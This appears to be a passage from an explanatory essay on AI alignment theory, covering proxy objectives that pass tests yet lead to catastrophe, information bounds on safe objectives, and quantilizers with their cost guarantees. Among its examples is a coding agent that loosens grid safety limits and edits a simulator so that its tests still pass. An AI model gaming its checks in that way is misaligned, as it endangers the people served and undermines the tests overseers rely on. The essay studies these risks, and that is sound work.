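Cross and colleagues study errors of this other kind. In their model, researchers train an agent and deploy it only after its values pass some test of similarity to human values. Cross and colleagues ask whether an agent that passes could still bring about the worst outcome.

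In the model, an *optimiser* is any process that takes a starting distribution over states and shifts probability towards states that the agent rates highly. With no optimising power, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the average rating, and as power grows without limit, the probability of states rated within any given distance of the maximum, however small, approaches 1. One such optimiser multiplies the probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)), where g(x) is the agent's rating of x and k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The agent's values are *catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each state some chance, average human value approaches its minimum as power grows without limit.

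The agent at the railway junction meets this definition, because it rates the crash above everything else. If the four settings start out equally likely, the average human value under the multiplying optimiser falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. A better starting distribution delays the crash but does not prevent it. If the crash starts with one chance in a million and sending both trains straight has nearly all the rest, the crash becomes the more likely of the two once k passes about 138.

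When the number of states N is finite, the test limits the error rate, which is the share of states that the agent and humans rate differently. A catastrophic agent needs one more error than there are perfect states, so with M perfect states (and at least three different human ratings) it can pass if the allowed error rate is at least (M + 1)/N. The junction has four settings, none of them perfect, so the researchers would have to rule out an error rate of one in four. But each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With twenty switches there are more than a million, so a catastrophic agent could pass even if the test allowed an error rate of only one in a million.

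This formula makes perfect states look more reassuring than they are. If humans rated sending both trains straight at 1.0, and the agent agreed but also gave the crash a 1.0, the agent would be indifferent between the two. Some optimisers would then crash the trains and others would not, so the agent does not count as catastrophic under a definition that requires a bad outcome from every optimiser. Extra perfect states make an agent less certain to ruin things, but they don't make it safe.

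### The thin spike

Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result for a continuous world, in which a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube. The coordinates could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human and agent ratings vary continuously from state to state, and both cover the full range from 0 to 1. An agent now passes if, for a state drawn at random from some probability density, the chance that the two ratings differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β. Cross and colleagues show that for any human values and any α and β above zero, however small, there is a catastrophic agent that passes.

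The proof constructs one out of the human ratings:

1. Find a state b that humans rate at 0.
2. Trim the human ratings very slightly at the top and bottom, by less than α, so that no state is rated 1 any more.
3. Around b, add a narrow spike that rises to exactly 1.
4. Around some other state, add a narrow spike down to 0, because the agent's ratings have to cover the whole scale.
5. Make both spikes so thin that the chance of drawing a state inside either one is less than β.

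The agent now agrees with humans almost everywhere, but the state it rates highest is one that humans rate lowest. Every optimiser ends up in that state in the limit. More testing does not help much. If the spike in the agent's ratings takes up a billionth of the probability, a million random checks will miss it 99.9% of the time.

This is consistent with the earlier point that a proxy with a small error everywhere is safe to maximise, because the researchers' test limits only how often the agent is badly wrong, not how wrong it can be in those cases. Continuity doesn't rule out the spike, because a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. If we knew that ratings couldn't change faster than some given rate, a tall spike would have to be fairly wide, and enough checks would find it. But the number of checks needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. For ten atoms in a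 box of side 1, with ratings that change by at most 10 per unit of distance, being sure would take more than 10³⁰ checks.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the spiked function unnatural and expect that if the test is strict, the most natural proxies that pass it will be well aligned with humans. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce.

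An obvious candidate is a distribution that favours simple functions, since some evidence suggests that machine-learning models favour them too. But simplicity is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the function, which depends on the programming language. The spiked function is very simple in a language that has a one-word command for it. The paper notes that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one wants. A useful estimate would have to be based on how real training works.

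The theorem therefore undermines the plan of certifying an agent by random testing and then letting it optimise without limit. It gives no reason to expect that a particular trained agent has a spike in its values. The authors take the theorem as an argument for designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which do not seek out the highest point.

### Getting the weights wrong

Their third result returns to attributes. The agent's values now rise with every attribute that humans care about, but the agent may trade the attributes off at different rates than humans do. Cross and colleagues call such values a *tradeoff proxy*. The states that matter are those on the frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, a tradeoff proxy that takes human value down to some level η or below exists if and only if some state on the frontier is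 worth η or less to humans.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer people, or buy cheaper ones and serve more. If the frontier extends to a state with the most meals possible and no satisfaction, then some agent that values both will choose that state.

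In Neth's example, the worst states on the frontier are the two corners, each worth about 4.25. An agent that values both happiness and beauty can therefore do as badly as one that doesn't value beauty at all, but only if its weights are far off. If it values happiness twice as much as beauty, it ends at about (3.74, 2.74), which has 97% of the best possible value. If it values happiness ten times as much, it still gets 76%. It gives up beauty completely only if it values happiness at least nineteen times as much.

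This tolerance depends on the example's curved frontier, along which each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. With a straight frontier, a small change in the weights can move the optimum from one corner to the other. Still, in this simple case the theorem is true and a bad proxy exists, yet a moderate error does very little damage.

Total catastrophe is also harder to produce when the proxy leaves out no attribute. For a tradeoff proxy to lead to the very worst state, there has to be a feasible state such that every other feasible state is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. The authors give the sharp corner of a tilted rhombus as an example and admit that such regions are not very natural. Total catastrophe cannot happen in Neth's example, because each corner is better than a state with no happiness and no beauty.

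### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to the question of likelihood. They treat human values as unknown and ask how much information about them a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to do acceptably well on average. Their agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score. They measure this information as the mutual information between the proxy and the true values, roughly the number of bits the designer has to send about those values to produce the proxy.

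A catastrophe is defined as any performance below a safety threshold, which lies between two values based on different kinds of ignorance. An untrained neural network contains no information about the world or human values, so a robot controlled by one will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The best average result from a plan chosen in such ignorance is the *contemporary value*. A superintelligent robot given a random objective, which also contains no information about the world or human values, would very competently rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best average result from maximising an uninformed objective is the *primordial value*. The definition is meant for situations in which the primordial value is far lower than the contemporary value.

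Their main theorem is that if an agent that maximises the proxy stays above the threshold, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;D\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the information that the proxy r̂ carries about the true values r\*. V† is the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of true value when the agent maximises an uninformed objective. Bern(p) is the distribution of a coin flip that lands heads with probability p, and D is the KL divergence between two such distributions. The remaining term, p_att, measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the highest chance the agent has of bringing about a particular outcome when aiming for it, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.

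The formula is easier to follow in the paper's toy case, where each outcome is randomly safe or unsafe, and randomly attainable or not. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time. One can then picture the outcomes as dealt at random into a million groups. Only one group is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will take the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group.

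The outcome the proxy ranks highest therefore has to be safe about half the time in a typical group, though by chance it would be safe one time in a million. That takes about 9 bits per group, which is the KL divergence in the formula, or about 9 million bits for a million groups. The divergence reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome, and 1/p_att is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer needs in reserve in case the others are unattainable.

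Nine million bits is only about a megabyte. The paper argues that realistic cases would need vastly more, and gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The agent's proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a disastrous blackout. The designers could fix any one loophole after finding it, but there are far too many to list in advance. An outcome here is the complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down. Since any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, the designers would need to specify millions or billions of such records.

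The terabyte figure is doubtful, though. In the paper's own analysis, the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome depends on what fraction of outcomes are safe, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one record in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough to pick one out. The figure reaches terabytes only if safe records are so rare that finding one takes about as much information as writing it out in full. So the size of the bound depends heavily on smallness, the rarity of good outcomes.

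### What if outcomes resemble one another?

An even more important assumption is that the true values of different outcomes are independent. On this assumption, learning that one blackout is terrible reveals nothing about another blackout that differs from it by a single line in a log file. The designer has to convey information about each outcome separately, so it is hardly surprising that a safe objective turns out to be long. Human values are not like this. People train reward models on a limited number of judgements precisely because they expect similar outcomes to have similar value. (The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are possible is independent of which are good.)

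The paper acknowledges the problem and partly relaxes the assumption. It divides the outcomes into cells that the agent knows. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and different cells have independent values, so the agent can generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound keeps the same form, except that p_att is now the chance of reaching *some* outcome in a given cell.

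How much this helps depends on whether similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Suppose each cell in the toy case contains a million outcomes, and one cell in a million is safe. If the outcomes in a cell are all attainable or all unattainable, the chance of reaching a cell is still one in a million and the bound is still about 9 million bits. If attainability is independent across outcomes, a cell has a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the bound drops to about 14 bits.

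Marklund and colleagues argue for something close to the first case because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. This is reasonable if the cells are narrow and their members differ only in trivial details, but much less plausible if the cells are broad. For example, "the grid stays up all year" covers an enormous range of records, and a capable agent could almost certainly bring about one of them. Human concepts tend to describe broad categories like this.

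The relaxed version also doesn't allow generalising from one cell to another. Yet a single principle, such as not killing people, rules out a huge number of futures that otherwise have little in common, so a proxy containing it would carry information about all of them. The authors say that their division into cells is unlikely ever to hold exactly, and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

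Their theorem is close to the extension of extremal Goodhart that Carlsmith described, but by assuming independence, it assumes the breakdown in correlation that he thought still needed explaining. If the best-scoring futures are so strange that people's past judgements are no guide to them, the theorem describes the consequences well. Grace disagrees with Yudkowsky's defenders about whether they are that strange. The theorem also concerns an agent that maximises without restraint. The same paper proves that, under a mild condition, an agent with limited optimisation can do better than the contemporary value even with a proxy that contains very little information.

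### How sensitive is value to error?

Together, these models show that value *can* be extremely sensitive to error. A proxy can be right about nearly every state, or include everything people care about, and still lead an unlimited maximiser to a terrible outcome. So neither high average accuracy nor a complete list of what matters is enough to guarantee safety.

None of the models establishes that small errors *usually* ruin the outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell come closest to a result about every proxy of a given kind, but the loss can be mild unless the omitted attribute is essential or can fall very far. Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy is ruinous but leave open whether anyone would end up with it. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about average performance, but only for values with far less structure than human values seem to have. Yudkowsky's thesis was about what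 will happen by default, and proving it would require a realistic account of the errors that remain after training.

Given these results, a designer could try to ensure that the proxy never greatly overrates a bad outcome, but this looks hopeless in a large outcome space. The designer could instead keep the agent from searching the whole space for such errors.

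## Why might the top one percent of outcomes still be worthless?

A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, as ranked by a proxy. A draw from the top 1% is unlikely to land on any particular error in the proxy if that error is rare enough under the base distribution. But a commenter on Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) objected that the top 1% could be worthless even if the proxy had no errors.

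### Betting on many proxies at once

Demski wrote the post in reply to Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, who had claimed that an agent could beat Goodhart's law by being uncertain about its goal. The agent has many candidate value functions instead of a single proxy, gives each a probability, and maximises their weighted average. Demski replied that an average of slightly wrong functions is itself slightly wrong, so maximising it should be dangerous too.

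Such an agent may leave nothing for some candidates, because a candidate's weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades it off against the others. Suppose an agent is 50% confident that it should make paperclips and 50% confident that it should make staples. If paperclips take slightly fewer resources to make, it will turn the whole universe into paperclips.

Armstrong answered that the agent would do better if human values are fragile. A plan might gain one point on candidate functions with a total weight of 90% and lose five points on the correct function, which has the other 10%. The weighted average rises by 0.4, so the agent goes ahead. If the plan instead destroyed something essential and the correct function fell by 100 points, the average would fall by 9.1 and the agent would reject the plan. This works only if the correct function, or something close to it, is among the candidates.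 Demski agreed that further assumptions are necessary, but he wasn't sure he wanted to make this one.

Another commenter thought the agent would mostly choose familiar plans, because the candidates agree about those. Demski doubted this would hold if the agent searched hard. There are far more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and some may get extreme scores from most candidates while being terrible according to the rest. He added that designers could explicitly build a system to stick to familiar plans, and that quantilization follows fairly directly from that aim.

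The commenter did not see how this would work, because if unfamiliar options outnumber familiar ones, most of the top few percent could be unfamiliar too. The commenter also argued from the fragility of value that if one ranked all possible configurations of the Earth's atoms from best to worst by human values, most of the top 1% would still not be worth much.

This ranking uses true value, so a better proxy would not help. The commenter called the problem fragility, but the objection rests on smallness.

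### The counting argument

Suppose that a random draw from the base distribution is good with probability g. Even if a quantilizer keeps every good option, these account for only g of the total probability q that it keeps, so

$$P(\text{good}) \le \frac{g}{q}.$$

The formula gives the same limit for every proxy. Even perfect knowledge of true value can't raise the good share above g/q, and a bad proxy can make it smaller. If g is at least as large as q, the formula sets no limit, and everything in the top fraction could be good.

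Suppose an outcome is good only if it meets 100 yes-or-no conditions, and a random outcome has an independent one-half chance of meeting each. Then g, the share of all outcomes that are good, is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The good share of the top 1% is at most a hundred times that, about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. Picking out the good outcomes takes 100 bits of information, and choosing from the top 1% supplies about 6.6. At best, the chooser is about as likely to succeed as someone who can guarantee six or seven of the conditions and must leave the other 93 or so to chance.

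If the ranking counts how many conditions each outcome meets, the top 1% meet about 63 on average, compared with 50 for outcomes in general. If value added up across the conditions, these outcomes would be moderately good. They are worthless only if failing any single condition makes an outcome worthless, and people who were unpersuaded by Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom have already rejected that for at least one condition.

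The result depends just as much on the conditions being independent. If they came in ten groups of ten, with the conditions in each group either all met or all unmet, g would be about one in a thousand, and up to 10% of the top 1% could be good. Many of the things people care about probably do go together to some extent; for example, a world with music almost certainly has air and somebody to listen.

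Demski likes quantilizers partly because a designer who is more certain about the values can safely apply more optimisation by making q smaller. But in the first version of the example, an even chance of a good outcome requires a q of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, and the proxy would then have to be almost perfect. If it gave the top score to every good outcome but also to one bad outcome in a billion, only about 8 in 10²² of the top-scoring outcomes would be good, and no choice of q could fix that. So the objection is correct if the base distribution covers all arrangements of atoms and good ones are this rare.

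### Motor commands and arrangements of atoms

Demski replied that the base distribution covers "actions, or plans, or policies", not configurations of atoms. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Demski suggested imagining a robot that sends random commands to its motors, rather than an agent that intelligently steers the planet into a random configuration.

Bringing about a randomly chosen outcome takes far more ability than acting at random. Moving the Earth's atoms into a random arrangement would require extraordinary engineering, and it would kill everyone. A robot that sends random commands to its motors, like the untrained one that Marklund and colleagues describe, will twitch and perhaps fall over.

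But the g/q limit applies to motor commands too. Suppose that making a cup of tea takes twenty steps and that a random command has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. The robot then succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, and choosing from the top 1% raises this to at most once in 10¹⁸. Nearly all of the commands in the top 1% still just make the robot twitch, so choosing among actions instead of outcomes makes failure much less harmful but doesn't make success any more likely.

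To be useful, a quantilizer also needs a base distribution in which success is reasonably common, such as one based on what people do. If a person in the robot's position would make tea one time in fifty, the top 1% could consist entirely of tea-making. If they would make it one time in five hundred, the quantilizer would succeed at most 20% of the time.

Demski also answered the doubt about unfamiliar options. Designers are supposed to build the base distribution from familiar behaviour, so a sample from it will very probably be familiar too, however many strange alternatives exist. He said this works if the quantilizer's own actions are the main thing that could make the world unfamiliar, as they might be if it were the only powerful AI. If other powerful AIs were transforming the world, ordinary human actions might have extraordinary results. Demski said he wasn't presenting these assumptions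 as entirely reasonable.

### One percent of what?

Both sides talk about a top percentage, but a percentage has no definite meaning until one chooses a *measure*, a rule for how much each option or set of options counts. Even counting every option equally isn't neutral, because the result depends on how one lists the options.

The same crash at the railway junction can be a common or a rare outcome, depending on how outcomes are counted. One of the four switch settings causes a crash, so it is one outcome in four. If the only outcomes listed are "crash" and "no crash", it is one in two. If the outcomes are arrangements of the trains' atoms, almost none contain intact trains, because there are vastly more ways to arrange those atoms as scrap or dust. If outcomes are weighted by how often human signallers set both switches wrongly, a crash is one in a million.

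Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose somebody picks a square field at random, with sides of up to 100 metres. If every side length is equally likely, half of the fields have sides shorter than 50 metres. If every *area* is equally likely, only a quarter do. Neither is the natural way to pick a field.

A measure that treats all arrangements of atoms as equally likely is not neutral, because it gives almost no probability to anything with structure, including all futures in which people still live on Earth tomorrow. Under a measure based on what people are likely to do today, such a future is close to certain, because most human actions leave the world much as it was. The world also already has a great deal of what people value.

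For example, suppose the world already meets 97 of the hundred conditions, and an ordinary human plan has a 99.9% chance of preserving each of these and a 50% chance of achieving each of the other three. About 11% of plans then end with all hundred conditions met, so every plan in the top 1% could be good. If the world met only 90 of the conditions, about 0.09% of plans would succeed, and at most 9% of the top 1% would be good. One failure still ruins everything, as before, but the share of good outcomes has risen by more than 25 orders of magnitude.

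A large part of the safety problem is therefore Demski and Garrabrant's question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. *Recursive Quantilizers II* proposes quantilizing over question-answering systems that can themselves be asked which distribution over such systems is safe to use. A system would then also have to learn the safe distribution, and it could presumably get this wrong too.

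### How rare are good futures?

It is more useful to ask how rare good futures are among those that might really happen than among all arrangements of the Earth's atoms, because nobody will ever draw a future at random from those arrangements. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill address this question in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the 2025 series *Better Futures* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future.

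They put the value of a future on a scale where extinction is 0 and a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A *mostly-great future* scores more than 0.5, so it is better than a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. A *eutopia* scores more than 0.9.

Their measure is a probability distribution over possible futures in which humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. They call a moral view *fussy* if futures that are mostly great by its standards are very unlikely on this distribution, say below 1%, and *easygoing* if such futures are likely.

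This is a far milder kind of smallness than the commenter had in mind. By definition, one future in ten thousand is at least as good as the best feasible one, so picking one of these takes about 13 bits, compared with 100 in the earlier example. (This figure is for all futures. With the futures in which people deliberately aim for the best taken out, as in the definition of fussiness, the share may be smaller.)

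Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, collaboration has replaced war, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They think this future could still have lost most of its potential value through a flaw that its inhabitants don't notice, even though an easygoing person would call it at least mostly great. For instance, it might treat digital minds as property when they ought to have rights. Or pleasure might be all that matters, in which case machines that experience pure bliss would have been a much better use of the resources that support people's lives of friendship and achievement. But if friendship and achievement do matter, a future full of bliss machines would be a disaster. There is often no option that is safe on every reasonable moral view.

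One explanation they offer is that the parts of value multiply, as Yudkowsky's verdicts on his cases suggest. In their toy model, value is the product of several factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. They treat a future at the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible one in this example, and it is worth 0.48.

In this model, the top 1% of futures are worth about 0.36 on average, which is three quarters of the best feasible value and more than ten times the value of a typical future. With twenty factors, the top 1% average only 0.00007, where a perfect score is 1. But the 99.9th-percentile future is then worth only 0.00013, so the top 1% still average about half of the best feasible value. Whether the top 1% are worthless therefore depends partly on whether one compares them with perfection or with what could realistically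 happen.

### Which moral views are easy to satisfy?

Moorhouse and MacAskill also go through the possible kinds of moral view to see which are easygoing. They begin with views on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Humanity's descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On such a view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, unless somebody also used the other galaxies well.

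Size isn't enough either, because some uses of resources may be far more valuable than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best possible experiences exceed ordinary ones by a much larger factor, even a universe full of happy people could fall far short of the best outcome. The survey is thin evidence about minds that don't exist yet, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves call such surveys preliminary.

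Views with an upper limit on value seem more promising, but many of them are fussy too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity can probably change the total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value is again roughly proportional to resources.

The limit might instead apply to the difference humanity makes, and it might be low enough that a common-sense utopia around one star would get halfway to it. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it adds them up separately, with a limit on each, and one star's worth of bad things does as much harm as one star's worth of good things does good. If the limit on the good is 1, a civilisation across 10²² stars that goes wrong at just one of them gets at most 1 for the good and loses 0.5 for the bad, so it does not count as mostly great.

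A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of terrible things and just enough good elsewhere to balance them. On this view, that future is no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. Their survey covers only views that can compare any two uncertain prospects and put numbers on them, and they note that some reasonable views can't. Someone who cares about freedom, kindness and the natural world but has no formula for combining them might be easygoing and not fit into the classification. The conclusion also depends on how one weighs the views. In one of their examples, a person splits their confidence equally among three views. Common-sense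 utopia scores 0.0001 under the one view without limits and 0.8 under each of the two limited views. The simple average is 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this way of averaging arbitrary, and the alternatives they find more plausible give more weight to the view without limits.

### A small fraction of a great deal

Some readers doubted that anyone can say what counts as best. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, one reader said that people disagree about this now, perhaps because humanity hasn't thought it through carefully. The reader added that even if careful thought would settle the matter, whoever controlled the first superintelligence could prefer chaos and suffering. One of the authors replied that the questions matter, but that the work is exploratory and it is still unclear how much anybody can do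 about them.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse defends what he calls "humanity forever" views, which are less open to changes in values than others. He says the series gives reasons to think these views are less tenable than they first appear, but that they are "not totally doomed". He also warns that the scale can mislead. Today's world with all the harm and pain removed might have only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, even though that description makes a future sound barren.

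The word "worthless" in the original objection is ambiguous in the same way. It could describe a universe of paperclips, which contains nothing anyone would want, or a common-sense utopia, which is worthless only compared with something unimaginably better. If a quantilizer's top 1% consisted of such utopias, many people would consider the method a great success, and only those with fussy views would regret the missed opportunity.

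An outcome that is rare among the possibilities can also be likely if people aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments in the series, including that people might converge on good values or compromise.

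A base distribution that copies people includes the results of their planning as well as their habits, so it can give a reasonable probability to things that would never come about by chance. Aeroplanes, for example, are rare among lumps of metal but common among the products of aircraft factories. The distribution can do this only for things that people already know how to aim for. If one human plan in a million would lead to a mostly-great future, at most one in ten thousand of the top 1% would.

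## What does choosing from the top percentile guarantee?

A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original distribution, which caps the probability of harmful outcomes as well as good ones. In 2015, Jessica Taylor used this to derive a limit on the expected harm from anything the proxy leaves out. She also showed that no other policy with the same limit gets a better proxy score.

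### The definition and how to run it

Write B(a) for the base probability of option a, and let a\* be the option at the cut, where the running total of base probabilities reaches q. The designer can break ties in proxy score in any way. The quantilizer picks option a with probability

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases}B(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above } a^*\\[4pt] 1-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{a' \text{ above } a^*}B(a') & \text{if } a=a^*\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below } a^*.\end{cases}$$

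Suppose that q is 1% and the three best-scoring options, in order from the best, have base probabilities of 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.5%. The quantilizer picks the best option 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The third straddles the 1% cutoff, so the quantilizer picks it the remaining 10% of the time instead of 50%.

When there are too many options to list, a system can approximate this by sampling. It draws n options from the base distribution, scores them, keeps the best qn and picks one of those at random. This preserves the cap of 1/q exactly, even for small n. A given draw produces option a with probability B(a), and the system selects that draw with probability at most 1/(qn), so over n draws the probability of choosing a is at most B(a)/q.

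A small sample lowers the proxy score somewhat. With q = 0.01 and n = 100, the system takes the best of 100 draws, which on average lies at about the 99.0th percentile, whereas a draw from the exact top 1% would average the 99.5th.

The system has to score at least 1/q options for each choice. If scoring each option takes a second, a choice takes under two minutes at q = 0.01 and more than eleven days at q = 0.000001. Searching directly for high-scoring options could be faster, but the system would then need another way to ensure that it found them in proportion to their base probabilities.

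Sampling also requires a trained model of the base distribution. In a comment thread on the Forethought newsletter, one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AIs called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's overview, *Quantilization*, likewise treats the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### The limit on hidden costs

Let c(a) be any cost of option a that is never negative, such as the money it loses or the number of people it injures. It can also be 1 if the option causes a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't. Let C be the expected cost of an option drawn from the base distribution. Taylor proved that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most C/q.

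The proof starts from the fact that Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q for every option. Options above the cut have exactly this probability and options below it have zero. The option at the cut gets only what is left over, which can't exceed B(a)/q because the running total has reached q by then. So

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{B(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{C}{q}.$$

For example, suppose a person in the system's position would cause a catastrophe one time in a million. The quantilizer would cause one at most one time in ten thousand at q = 0.01, and at most one time in a hundred thousand at q = 0.1. If the person's choices do an average of $50 of damage that the proxy ignores, the quantilizer's choices at q = 0.01 do an average of at most $5,000.

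The theorem is useful because the designer doesn't have to know what the cost is or which options carry it. The same limit holds simultaneously for every cost the designer forgot.

The limit is a worst case, reached when all of the harm comes from plans above the cut. This happened with the thousand plans, where the one gaming plan had the highest proxy score and choosing from the top 1% made it exactly a hundred times as likely to be chosen. If the harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the quantilizer is no more dangerous than the base distribution.

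The theorem also helps answer an old objection to *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that clears some threshold. The objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to clear the threshold. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would build one once in a billion choices, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 would do so at most once in ten million.

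The proof needs the cost to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Carey extends the theorem to cases where an option can also have hidden benefits, up to some maximum m. If the base distribution's average hidden loss, after subtracting these benefits, is at most k, then the quantilizer's is at most

$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,m.$$

With q = 0.01, k = 0.001 and m = 1, this limit is 99.1 instead of 0.1. It is much weaker because common benefits can offset rare disasters in the average, and the quantilizer may keep the disastrous actions while excluding the beneficial ones.

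### Why no other policy scores higher

Suppose a designer requires the expected cost to be at most C/q for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single option a and 0 to everything else. Its expected value under the base distribution is B(a), so any acceptable policy must choose a with probability at most B(a)/q. The same reasoning applies to every option.

Every option therefore has a maximum probability. A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score possible within these limits by giving the highest-scoring option its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

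For instance, suppose the best option has a score of 10 and a base probability of 0.2%, and the next best has a score of 9 and a base probability of 0.8%. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks the best option 20% of the time and the next best 80% of the time, for an average score of 9.2. A policy that always picked the best option would average 10, but it would make that option 500 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If all the hidden cost were on that option, the expected cost would also rise by a factor of 500.

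Subtracting a penalty for unusual behaviour from the proxy score and maximising the result does not give similar protection, because the agent still settles on one option. If there are a million equally likely options, settling on one makes it a million times as likely. Carey points out that the possible hidden loss grows without limit as the number of options does, for every algorithm that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to demonstrations.

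The optimality result is about the proxy score, so it doesn't imply that a quantilizer gets the most true value or that a smaller q is better. A designer who knows something about the likely costs may be able to improve on a quantilizer, since the policy no longer has to guard against every conceivable cost.

### How to choose q

If the expected harm under the base distribution is C and the designer can tolerate an expected harm of at most T, then q should be at least C/T. For example, if a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution and the designer can tolerate a chance of one in ten thousand, q should be at least 0.01. The smallest q that meets this limit gives the highest proxy score.

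Another approach is to put the proxy and the hidden loss on the same scale and choose the q with the best guaranteed total. Suppose that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, so the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2. If the average hidden loss under the base distribution is k, the quantilizer is guaranteed a true value of at least

$$1-\frac{q}{2}-\frac{k}{q}.$$

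The table uses k = 0.0002.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.0002 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.002 | 0.948 |
| 0.02 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 0.980 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 0.2 | 0.800 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | 2 | −1.000 |

The best choice here is q = √(2k), or 0.02. Lowering q from 0.02 to 0.0001 raises the proxy score by less than 0.01 and adds up to 1.99 of hidden loss. If k were 0.02, a hundred times larger, the best q would be 0.2 and the guarantee would fall to 0.8. If k is 0.5 or more, the designer should just imitate the base distribution, because the possible gain in proxy score never makes up for the extra risk.

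Both approaches need an estimate of how harmful the base distribution is. If n independent trials produce no catastrophe, a statistician can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about three million catastrophe-free trials. People have made enough cups of tea to provide that evidence for tea-making. Nobody has a comparable record for plans that could affect the whole world, so C is partly a guess for those plans.

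The resulting q applies only to a single decision. A system that makes many decisions needs a separate analysis, because the risks can accumulate or interact.

### Returning to the thin spike

A maximiser using the spiked proxy that Cross and colleagues constructed ends up in one of the worst states, however thin the spike is, but a quantilizer using the same proxy usually doesn't.

If the proxy and true value disagree on options with a total base probability of b, the quantilizer picks one of these options with probability at most b/q. This exact limit is an inference from Taylor's theorem and does not appear in either paper. It follows from assigning a cost of 1 to those options and 0 to the rest, which makes the expected cost under the base distribution b.

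If the spike takes up a billionth of the base distribution and q is 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of choosing an option in it. If two ratings count as disagreeing only when they differ by more than 0.05, and every option above the cut has a proxy score of at least 0.9, then the quantilizer's choice has a true value of at least 0.85, except with probability at most b/q.

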